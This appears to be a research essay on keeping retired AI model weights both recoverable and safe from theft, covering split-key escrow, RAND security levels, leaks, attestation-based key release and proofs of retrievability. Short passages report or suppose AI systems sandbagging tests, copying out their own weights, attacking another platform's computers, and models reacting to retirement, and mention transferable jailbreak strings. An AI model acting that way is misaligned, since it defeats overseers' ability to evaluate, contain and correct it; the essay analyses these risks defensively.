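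AES-256, which encrypts the weights, is in much less danger. The best known quantum attack would make its key roughly as hard to guess as a 128-bit key, which would still take about 10³⁸ steps. Quantum computers don't threaten Shamir's shares.

The danger is greater for an owner who encrypts each retired model's data key with a public key and stores the encrypted key next to the ciphertext. If the owner used RSA in 2026, anyone who copied the encrypted key and the ciphertext could open the model in 2050 without stealing anything from an escrow agent. Switching to a better method in 2035 would protect only copies made after the switch.

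IANA uses a 2,048-bit RSA root key. It chooses the length to last for an estimated five years of use and can change it when it next replaces the key. An archive owner has to choose a length that will last for the whole life of the ciphertext.

NIST published its first standards for public-key encryption designed to resist quantum computers in August 2024. These methods have had less scrutiny than older ones. In 2022, two Belgian researchers broke SIKE, a candidate that NIST had not standardized, in about an hour on a single processor core. The cautious choice is to encrypt each copy with both an old and a new method, so that a thief has to break both.

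An owner can split the archive key offline and carry the shares to the holders on paper, which leaves no network messages for an attacker to record and decrypt later. But if the holders refresh their shares over a network, an attacker could record all the messages, break their encryption decades later, work out what each holder had added to their share, and use that to update old shares the attacker had stolen.

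## Is it worse for archived weights to be stolen or to be lost?

Whether an owner should choose a 3-of-5 or a 4-of-5 split depends on how much worse theft would be than loss. Both are irreversible, because a company can't retrain a lost model exactly or recall stolen weights. Loss mainly affects the developer, researchers, some users and perhaps the model itself, whereas a thief could use a stolen model to harm anyone.

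Theft would almost certainly be worse than loss for a new model with dangerous skills, but loss would probably be worse for most models that left service several years ago.

### The attackers RAND had in mind

The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights* by RAND (2024), an American research institute. Its researchers interviewed about 30 specialists from AI companies, government and the security industry. They then defined five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker:

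| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies, which can run more than 100 a year |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities |

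The specialists also estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with 38 methods of attack against an average technology company with ordinary security. They gave the best criminal groups a 60–80% chance of getting closer to the weights through bribery, and a state's top-priority operation more than 80%. These are rough averages of opinions, but a law firm with ordinary security would probably be no better protected.

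If an attacker had a 70% chance of bribing someone at each of five key holders, he would get at least three shares 84% of the time, so a 3-of-5 split would be weaker than a single key. Splitting a key makes theft more likely when bribes usually succeed, just as it makes loss more likely when holders are unreliable. The calculation ignores the risk that one of the holders would report him, though he would have to approach several.

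RAND advised keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. At SL3, at most 20 people can copy the weights, and no third-party service has access to them. SL4 bans third parties from the weights and from the protected area around them. SL5 adds an "irrecoverable key policy", which allows no other means of access if someone loses a password or security key. A company that followed this policy would have to accept losing a model rather than keep a spare key.

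That policy suits models in daily use better than archives. RAND was studying theft and did not cover the availability of models. A company that serves a model to customers has working copies in several places, so it would rarely lose the model by losing a key, whereas an archive may have only one key. A split key might satisfy the policy if the shares were the only way to open the archive, because there would be no alternative route to forbid.

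### Newer standards

RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In a later essay for IFP, a Washington think tank, some of the same researchers proposed a national programme to reach it. They warned that AI models would increasingly help attackers with few resources.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of detailed requirements that companies are meant to be able to meet by 2028 or 2029. The requirements are designed for an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. They are meant to protect the availability of models as well as their secrecy, but they cover only models above a capability threshold that each company sets. The main example is a company close to automating AI research, and a retired model could easily fall below the threshold.

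An archive might reach SL5, the top security level, sooner than a working service. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), companies can already use proven technology to build SL5 data centres for running models. These require limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them mainly for uses such as national security. Those limits would severely hamper many commercial services, but an archive hardly needs connections or new software.

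### Thefts and leaks so far

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But RAND counts one or perhaps two leaks of leading models. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral followed in January 2024. Both leaks seem to have come from people outside the companies. Meta had been giving LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

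Two leaks are a small sample, but both developers had handed out complete, usable models. An archive owner who gives outsiders only key shares avoids that mistake.

The owner's staff are a risk too. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, staff had told OpenAI's leaders that outsiders could obtain sensitive information about its technology fairly easily. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. The charge is unproven and doesn't concern weights. Still, an AI company's own copy of an archive key may not be safer than a lawyer's.

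### What a thief could do with a new model

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework reserved that level for models that can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI restricts who can use those abilities, but a thief with the weights could ignore the restrictions.

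*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that someone who obtained a model's weights could strip out its safeguards and distribute the result at scale, and that a rival country that obtained them could erase what may be years of technological advantage. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentions a recent case in which people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, but it would probably never find out about similar misuse of a stolen copy.

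Losing a retired model is very unlikely to do as much harm as a serious attack of this kind. If stolen weights stayed as dangerous as they were on the day of release, owners should choose very high thresholds and accept the risk of losing their archives.

### How fast the danger fades

Stolen weights are dangerous mainly because they give the thief something he could not get otherwise, and that advantage shrinks as developers release open models that anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Companies usually keep a model in service for much longer than that:

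| Model | Released | Retired | Age at retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | February 2026, from ChatGPT | 21 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026, planned | 16 months |

If the four-month gap had held throughout, open models would have caught up with each of these models at least nine months before it was retired. A thief who broke into the archive on its first day would have got an older model that was roughly as good as one anyone could download for free.

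However, a broad average can hide large gaps in particular skills. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open model Kimi K3, told CBS News that its model trailed the best closed ones overall but beat some of them at rebuilding software from scratch. Open models can also match a closed one overall while lagging in biology or hacking. If open models took three years to match a closed model's dangerous skill, someone who stole that model 13 months after its release would have the skill 23 months before it became openly available.

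Thieves also have other ways to get a model's abilities. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to US agencies, six China-based firms extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which doesn't require the other model's weights. Nobody can distil a model while it is encrypted in an archive, but a firm that can query the archived model's more capable successor has little reason to steal the old weights.

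The fading strongly affects the choice of threshold. Suppose that theft would be 100 times as bad as loss during a model's first three years in the archive and harmless afterwards. If the key is equally likely to be stolen at any time in 50 years, only 6% of the risk falls in those three years. Theft is then on average six times as bad as loss, if loss is equally bad whenever it happens. With the invented failure rates used earlier, a 4-of-5 split is better at a ratio of 100, and a 3-of-5 split is better at a ratio of six. Even if half the risk fell in the first three years, the ratio would be 50, and 3-of-5 would still be better.

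This reasoning applies to each model, not to each key. If a company keeps encrypting newly retired models with the same archive key, the key always opens something recent, so its theft never becomes harmless.

### What old weights reveal about new models

A thief could use an old model's weights to find attacks that work on newer models, even if the old model's own abilities are no longer useful. In 2023, a team led by Carnegie Mellon University researchers used the weights of open models to find strings of characters that made those models answer harmful requests. Many of the same strings also worked on ChatGPT, whose weights the researchers didn't have, though they rarely worked on Claude. A closed model's direct predecessor might be more useful for finding such attacks than an unrelated open model, because the two closed models may share training data and methods.

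RAND notes that a thief might also infer a model's architecture, the structure of its connections, from the weights. The model's successors may use a similar design. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to such design knowledge. It leaves each organization to decide which insights deserve protection by weighing an insight's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it.

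A developer can partly measure this risk because it has both the old weights and the new model. Its staff can look for attacks on the old model and count how many also work on the new one. If almost none do, the old weights have lost most of their value to an attacker. The developer would need to repeat the test for each new generation, but the risk should shrink as its designs change.

### What a loss would cost

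If archived weights were lost, researchers could no longer run new tests on the old model. They could still use published answers and test scores to compare some of its behaviour with that of newer models, but they couldn't examine its internal workings with newly invented methods or repeat an experiment that another team doubts. If a company discovered years later that an insider had tampered with a model before its release, the archived weights might be the only good evidence.

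Users' interests are harder to weigh. In *On model weight preservation*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström regards the public's attachment to GPT-4o as misguided because he thinks its flattery may have reinforced people's prejudices. He accepts that keeping old models makes commercial sense and considers researchers' need for them fairly uncontroversial.

Loss might also harm the model, if it has interests at all. *Model weight preservation*, a post on the newsletter Meditations on Digital Minds, supports keeping weights but doubts that this does much for the model directly. The doubt turns on what kind of thing might have interests:

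| What might have interests | Does one stored copy of the weights preserve it? |
|---|---|
| The model as a pattern of numbers | Yes, though the pattern may not be what can suffer or benefit |
| A particular machine running the model | No, because the company reuses the machine |
| A single conversation, which may move between machines | Probably not, because the conversation has ended |

The post compares weights to DNA. If someone kept your DNA after your death and grew happy people from it, you would not survive as one of them, and their happiness would not make up for wrongs done to you. One objection is that weights contain most of a model's psychology, whereas DNA does not contain a person's. The post argues in response that even an exact psychological double in a distant galaxy would not help you survive.

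This reply is weaker than it looks because the distant double has no connection with you, while a restored model is a copy of the original weights. The post acknowledges this difference when it considers the idea that a being might survive through anything it causes to share most of its psychology. On that view, an archived copy could help at least some of the model's instances survive, though probably not all.

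Keeping every machine would cover more of the possibilities but cost far more. The writer asked three AI models for estimates, and each put the storage of one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at under $100 a year. Their estimates for preserving all the hardware that runs it were between a million and 100 million times higher. Chatbot estimates are weak evidence, but no company is likely to retire its machines along with each model.

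The post finds more value in the precedent. Preserving weights may encourage companies to avoid irreversible acts, and may help persuade future AI systems that cooperating with people is worthwhile. An accidental loss would damage that precedent, because a company that promised to keep its models and then lost the key would show that it didn't take the promise very seriously.

### Should a dangerous model be kept at all?

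Häggström thinks the reasons for preserving weights add up to a considerable case, although he rejects one of them. Anthropic hopes that models will behave better when facing retirement if they know the company will keep their weights. Häggström replies that a company should never build a model whose annoyance it has to fear.

His main objection is that some models may be too dangerous to keep. Tests before release can miss dangerous abilities, because a capable model might deliberately perform badly and users have often discovered new abilities months after a launch. He imagines a company finding out that a model already in use has extreme skills in biological weapons, hacking or improving itself, and having to shut it down quickly. Keeping the weights might then be unacceptably reckless, because an outsider could steal them, or the model or a related AI system could copy them out. He concludes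 that if such a situation is plausible, Anthropic should not have promised to keep its models.

*Model weight preservation* calls this concern fairly compelling. A firm promise to preserve weights might make it easier to strike deals with AI systems that don't share people's goals. But the paper doubts that anyone would believe an unconditional promise, and prefers one with exceptions for safety. Anthropic's constitution for Claude now has an exception for extreme cases, but it isn't clear that a newly discovered danger would count.

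A commenter on Häggström's post suggested keeping such a model offline in a high-security facility for a limited time so researchers could find out how it became dangerous, then deleting it. This would preserve most of the scientific value, because the most urgent questions would come early.

An archived model isn't running, so it can't copy itself out, but it's now plausible that a different AI system could steal its weights. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78* that in July OpenAI's own models attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Thiergart and colleagues treat AI systems that try to take weights as a kind of insider threat, but their first draft has no specific defences against them. An AI system would find it much harder to collect paper shares from several vaults than to break into a server.

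The case for deleting archived weights is strongest when the model has a dangerous skill that its successors lack, for example because the company removed the relevant material from their training data. If the company's current models have the same skills, a thief would rather steal those, and their weights are on many machines that are connected to customers. Deleting the archived copy would then reduce the risk only slightly and destroy all the evidence about the older model.

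### Could theft wrong the model?

If models have interests, a thief might violate them by running thousands of copies in conditions the developer would not allow, or by retraining the model to help with things it used to refuse.

The doubts about preservation don't remove this worry, and may even strengthen it. If only running copies or conversations can suffer, losing stored weights hurts none of them, because stored weights aren't running. A thief would start new ones and might treat them badly. On this view, theft is worse for models than loss, even though the weights survive.

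If the interests belong to the pattern of numbers, the comparison is harder. Loss ends the pattern, while theft leaves it intact but puts a copy under someone else's control. The developer could still treat its own copy well. Philosophers disagree about whether a bad existence is better than none even for people, so they are unlikely to settle the question for language models soon.

*Model weight preservation* suggests giving models a neutral summary of the arguments about preservation, then asking for their views in the interviews Anthropic holds before retiring them. An interviewer could also ask whether the model would rather be lost or stolen. A model that has learned to avoid harming people would probably choose loss, though that answer might reflect its training more than any interest of its own. The post advises against simply deferring to such answers, since that could be unsafe.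 They would still be useful because they are easy to collect and there is very little other evidence on the subject.

### What would move the balance

A model's age matters mostly because it gives others time to catch up, and its abilities matter most when nobody else has released anything that can do the same.

| Archived model | Probably worse | What could reverse this |
|---|---|---|
| Recently retired, with a dangerous skill that open models lack | Theft | Open models acquire the skill |
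| Used only inside the company and never released | Theft, since outsiders don't know what it can do | Tests show nothing that open models can't do |
| Recently retired, with no skill that open models lack | Loss, by a small margin | Its weights prove useful for attacking current models |
| Retired ten or more years ago | Loss | Someone finds a dangerous skill that no open model has |

These verdicts assume that developers keep releasing strong open models. If governments banned them or developers stopped releasing them, the gap could grow from months to years, and old weights would stay valuable to thieves for longer. Cheaper hardware will let more people run a stolen model, but those people will also be able to run any open model of the same size.

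A confirmed theft would also be informative, especially if investigators could establish what the thieves wanted. If the thieves took a three-year-old model and ignored a newer one, that would be evidence that old weights are worth more than the argument from open models implies.

An owner can compare the two risks by asking whether it would publish the weights today. If it would, theft no longer matters much, and publishing them would also make loss very unlikely. If it would refuse because the model can still do something dangerous, theft is probably the greater worry. If it would refuse only to protect trade secrets, theft would cost it money, while loss would also deprive researchers, users and possibly the model of something money can't replace.

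## What arrangement would keep archived weights both recoverable and secure?

Nobody can restore an archived model without both its ciphertext and its archive key. A good arrangement keeps both within reach of the right people and stops a thief from getting the pair. Four designs cover most of what an AI company might do:

| Design | Who holds the archive key | Who holds the ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
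| In-house | A few of the company's officers | The company |
| Lawyer | The same officers, plus a law firm with a complete copy | The company |
| Split key | Five outside institutions with one share each, any three of which can rebuild the key | The company |
| Split key with a second copy | The same five institutions | The company and a separate outside custodian |

In both split-key designs, the company keeps neither the complete private key nor a share of it. Its staff can still add newly retired models because encryption needs only the public key. If the company held a share that was lost when it shut down, only four holders would remain, and the archive would be permanently locked if two of them lost their shares.

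### Five events

| Event | In-house | Lawyer | Split key | Split key with a second copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last key officer leaves | Probably lost | Recoverable | Recoverable | Recoverable |
| The company fails | Lost, or sold to a stranger | Key survives, ciphertext may not | Key survives, ciphertext may not | Recoverable |
| Two insiders collude | Stolen | Stolen | Safe from theft, but they could delete the ciphertext | Safe |
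| A state burgles one holder | Stolen, since the company holds everything | Key stolen | One useless share stolen | One useless share stolen |
| A forged release request arrives | No outsider to deceive | One mistake releases the key | Three mistakes release the key | Three mistakes release the key |

An in-house archive can fail for a reason as ordinary as a resignation. If the last officer who knows the passphrase leaves without passing it on, the company still owns the device that contains the key but can't use it. Any of the other designs would survive this.

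Leaving a copy of the key with a law firm does not protect the weights against collusion within the company. An officer who can use the key and a colleague who can reach the storage could still steal the weights together. If the key were split into shares held by other people, the same two employees could take only the ciphertext. No archive design, however, prevents them from copying the weights before the model is retired.

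If a law firm holds the whole key, a state that burgles the firm needs only the ciphertext, which a cautious owner assumes has already leaked. If the key is instead split among five institutions so that any three shares can rebuild it, the state has to burgle two more. A state could also order holders in its own territory to hand over their shares, so the owner should place no more than two of the five in any one country.

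Splitting the key among five holders helps against forgery only if they use separate evidence to check requests. A forger who has a 10% chance of fooling any one holder has about a 0.9% chance of fooling at least three of the five if they check separately, but nearly a 10% chance if they all rely on the same forged court order.

### Why escrowing the key is not enough

If the company stored its encrypted weights with a cloud provider, then closed and left the bills unpaid, the provider would eventually delete them. Even if all five institutions had kept their shares of the key, and three of them could meet and rebuild it in an afternoon, they would have nothing to decrypt.

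Some invented figures give an idea of how much this matters. Take the 3-of-5 split from earlier, with a 0.86% chance that the owner loses the key and a 0.12% chance that a thief gets it. Add a 20% chance over the life of the archive that the company's ciphertext disappears, and a 5% chance that an outside custodian's copy does. Finally, give a thief a 20% chance of obtaining the ciphertext from each place that stores it. If all these accidents are independent, the results are:

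| | Ciphertext at the company only | Ciphertext at the company and a custodian |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can restore the model | 20.7% | 1.8% |
| A thief gets both key and ciphertext | 0.02% | 0.04% |

Even if the escrow agents never lost a share, the chance of losing the weights would fall only from 20.7% to 20%. The second copy of the ciphertext reduces that chance far more. It doubles the risk of theft, but that risk remains tiny because a thief also needs three shares.

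The custodian of the second copy should hold no share of the key, and ideally shouldn't know who does. Giving the law firm both the ciphertext and the whole key would be simpler, and the models would still be recoverable if the company failed, but one burglary or one dishonest partner would then be enough for every model to be stolen.

The second copy also has to be complete. Two terabytes of encrypted weights are useless to a custodian without the small encrypted data key that goes with them. Restoring the model also takes the configuration files and the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers a model processes.

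A standard format already exists for checking that such a package is complete. OpenSSF (2025), a foundation that works on the security of open-source software, describes a signature file containing a signed list of every file in a model's package, with each file's hash. Anyone who opens the package decades later can tell whether a file is missing or altered, as long as they have the signer's public key. The company should make one such list for the encrypted package, which the custodian can check without decrypting anything, and a second, encrypted list for the restored files.

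### Separate keys, notice and delay

An owner can add safeguards to the split-key design, though each makes legitimate recovery a little harder.

If each model has its own archive key, restoring one model doesn't expose the rest. The owner can also set a higher threshold for a model with dangerous skills. A legal order to delete one model is easier to carry out too, because once three of the five holders have destroyed their shares of that model's key, the remaining two can't rebuild it. The court would still have to trust that the three kept no copies.

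If each of 30 models has its own key, split among five holders, someone has to label, check and replace 150 shares. Separate keys also don't help against theft if each holder keeps all 30 shares in one envelope, because a burglar who takes three envelopes can open all 30 models, as with a single key. Limiting that damage would require different holders for different models, and even one set of good holders is hard to find. A reasonable compromise would be separate keys for the few models that still have unusual skills, and one shared key for each five years' worth of the others.

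The owner can also require any holder who receives a release request to tell the company and the other four holders first. This takes almost no effort and prevents a forger from approaching three holders without the company's knowledge. But the holders then need one another's contact details, and a thief who steals one holder's list learns where the rest are. A forwarding service could pass messages on without revealing names, though it would have to last for decades too.

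A court might order a holder to release its share of the key and keep the order secret. Holders could partly guard against this by sending each other a monthly statement that no request has arrived and treating a missing statement as a warning. Whether a judge would allow this varies by country.

If the archive also has a public delay, such as the three months suggested earlier, the delay should start only once every other holder has confirmed receiving the notice, so that a forger can't exploit an out-of-date email address. The contract has to say who may object and who decides. Otherwise, a rival company could block a legitimate release indefinitely by filing a new objection before each delay ends.

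The delay has to apply to everyone, including the company, because a forger could otherwise avoid it by pretending to be the company. The company may want an old model quickly, perhaps to investigate an incident, so staff who expect to need a model soon should postpone archiving it.

Notice and delay protect only against deception. The mathematics does not enforce the delay, so three holders who agree to open the archive can do so immediately.

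### Release only to verified hardware

Once three honest holders have rebuilt a key, whoever receives it can decrypt the weights and copy them anywhere. Some newer processors can help limit this by running a program inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read. The processor can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running there. A key server can check the attestation and release the key only to approved software.

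In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells this kind of isolated computing, published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for releasing model weights this way. It is meant for developers whose customers want to run valuable models on their own servers, where only a contract would otherwise restrain what the customers do with the weights. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) quotes Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, as saying that the standard "protects the model from the customer".

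Siddique explains the design in an article for an industry group, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. Put together with OPAQUE's launch material, a release works like this:

1. The developer and the key's custodian both sign a manifest. It identifies the weights and lists the approved software by its measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint of the software's state.
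2. The customer's machine asks the custodian's key broker, a server that controls the key, for access. The broker sends back a random challenge that works only once.
3. The machine's processor signs an attestation that covers the challenge, the measurement of the software now running and a new public key made for this occasion. If the manifest requires it, the graphics chip supplies evidence too.
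4. The broker checks the signatures, whether anyone has revoked the chips' certificates, and whether the measurement is on the approved list.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key with the new public key, so that only the program that made the request can read it.

Step 5 stops an attacker who forwards a genuine machine's attestation as his own. The broker would accept the attestation, but the attacker couldn't decrypt the key it sent back. The broker's trusted manifest also has to be set in advance, because otherwise an attacker could write and sign a manifest approving his own software and send it with his request.

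The machine must then renew its permission regularly. If it misses a renewal, it has to stop running the model and erase the key.

OPAQUE did not invent the general idea. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* documents a similar sequence. The provider encrypts the model and sets the release policy, and a key broker checks the evidence from the customer's machine.

### What the hardware check leaves open

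The Weight Custody Manifest is an early draft. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip and on AMD and Intel servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. The published example instead runs the broker and the customer's program together in one ordinary process, with invented hardware evidence and a placeholder key. When Siddique ran the example, the broker released the key to the approved software and refused it when he changed the measurement. This shows that the decision rule works, but the test did not involve the chips.

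The 91 public tests have the same limit. They all pass, but they use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of graphics chips. Siddique describes them as a self-test, not independent certification.

The more serious weakness is in the hardware. Attestation depends on the signing key inside the chip staying secret, and according to Help Net Security, an attacker who extracts that key can produce signatures that look the same as the chip's own. Researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips, and a thief who owns the machine can take as long as he needs to try one. The check therefore protects weights better in a reputable data centre than on a machine controlled by a government determined to get them.

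Software the developer has approved can still expose the weights if it has a function for exporting them. Siddique also warns that marking a program "expired" doesn't prove that the key has gone from the machine's memory.

For an archive, time is a bigger problem than any of these. A manifest written in 2026 would approve software for chips that hardly anyone will still have in 2060. By then, the chips' makers may have stopped publishing the certificates and revocation lists that the broker needs. A new manifest could cover newer machines, but the design requires the developer's signature, and the developer may no longer exist. Whoever inherited the right to sign could approve any machine they chose, so the signing key would need as much protection as the archive key.

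If the broker held the complete archive key on a server, thieves would again have a single target. Each holder could instead check the machine's attestation separately and encrypt its share with the machine's new public key, so that the key came together only inside the isolated program. No one would then have to reassemble the key in the open, which is one of the weak points of any split key. But the holders would need a fallback for when the hardware check no longer works, and any three of them could use it to rebuild the key, so the check limits only what the person who receives a model can do.

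Expiring permission seems most useful while the company is still in business. The company could, for instance, lend a retired model to a university for six months and let the permission lapse afterwards. I would not make the long-term recovery of an archive depend on expiring permission.

### Proving that the ciphertext still exists

All the designs assume that whoever promised to keep the ciphertext has kept it. The regular proofs of retention that AI companies would publish, mentioned earlier as an alternative to outside key holders, are meant to check this without anyone handing over a file.

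Publishing the file's hash again each year would not prove that a company still has the file, because it could delete the two terabytes and keep the 32-byte hash. A checker could ask for the hash of the file combined with a new random number, which would force the company to read the whole file. But the checker would need her own copy to know the right answer.

Juels and Kaliski (2007), in *PORs*, defined a better test, the proof of retrievability, with which an archive shows that it still has enough data for the owner to recover the entire file. The checker stores very little and the archive reads very little, however long the file is. A simplified version goes like this:

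1. Before storing the ciphertext, the owner adds redundant data, which makes it a little over 5% larger. Anyone can then rebuild the file if up to 5% of its blocks are missing.
2. The owner attaches to each block a short tag that nobody else can forge.
3. From time to time, a checker asks for 100 blocks chosen at random, and the archive returns them with their tags.

If more than 5% of the blocks are missing, the chance that all 100 requested blocks are present is less than 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If fewer are missing, the redundant data can replace them. An archive that passes the test can therefore almost certainly still recover the file. With four-kilobyte blocks, the test reads about 400 kilobytes out of two terabytes.

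Later schemes shorten the answers and let anyone act as the checker. If a company posts its own proofs, the questions would have to be chosen at random by a source it doesn't control, because a company that could predict them could keep only the blocks needed to answer them.

### Is a proof safer than escrow?

The proposal's claim to be strictly safer than escrow is right about theft, since a published proof gives a thief nothing to steal. The proposal also puts the cost of storing a model with redundancy for 30 years at about $10,000, so cost is not a good reason to avoid storing one.

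A company could register a file full of zeros and prove for decades that it still had it. The proposal acknowledges this and relies on an outside auditor to certify that the registered file is a real model. But an auditor who examines the weights is one more person who might steal them, even if the rules forbid copying.

The company also has to choose which version of the file to register:

| Registered file | What a valid proof shows | Drawback |
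|---|---|---|
| The unencrypted weights | The company has a usable model | It must decrypt the weights for every proof, or leave them unencrypted |
| The ciphertext | The company has the ciphertext | It may have lost the key |

Registering the ciphertext is much safer, but it doesn't show that the key works. Some election systems let each trustee do part of a decryption with their own share, so the trustees can read a result without assembling the key. The people holding shares of the archive key could do the same once a year with a short test message that an outsider has encrypted with the key's public half. If three of them together recover the right text, the key still works. The drawback is that each holder has to take a share out of its vault and type it into a computer.

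A proof also covers only the moment of the test, as Fabrizio Baiardi, a computer scientist at the University of Pisa, notes in his course slides, *Proof of Retrievability*. A storage provider can tell a small test from a request for the whole file, so it can pass every test and still refuse to return the file. Baiardi says the tests are meant to give early warning, so that the owner can replace a failing provider in time.

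An early warning that the company's ciphertext has failed the test helps only if another copy exists. If the company itself fails, the proofs stop. Proofs therefore can't replace escrow, but they would fit well into the design with a second copy, where the company and the custodian could each test the other's copy and replace it if it failed.

Two custodians could cheat by keeping one copy between them and passing blocks back and forth whenever either is tested. Armknecht and colleagues (2016) studied how to prove that several copies exist, and noted that the methods then available used a lot of bandwidth because the owner had to prepare and upload every copy. That is a burden for someone with a large, busy cloud account, but an archive owner who retires a few models a year can easily encrypt each one twice, under different data keys, and deliver the copies on hard drives. Neither custodian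 could then answer a test with the other's copy.

### Which parts exist today

A company could build the split-key design with a second copy this year, because other organizations already use the parts it needs. The further safeguards are less mature:

| Part | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a key among several holders | ICANN does it with individual volunteers, and Ledger with companies | Doing it for retired models, as far as AI companies have said |
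| A second custodian for the ciphertext | Ordinary practice for backups | Contracts that keep a model's ciphertext safe after its developer closes |
| Notice and delay | Software escrow contracts that give the developer ten business days to object | A public delay of several months |
| Release to verified hardware | NVIDIA's documented design and OPAQUE's developer preview | Use in an archive that has to last for decades |
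| Proof of retrievability | Published schemes, starting in 2007 | Regular public proofs by an AI company |
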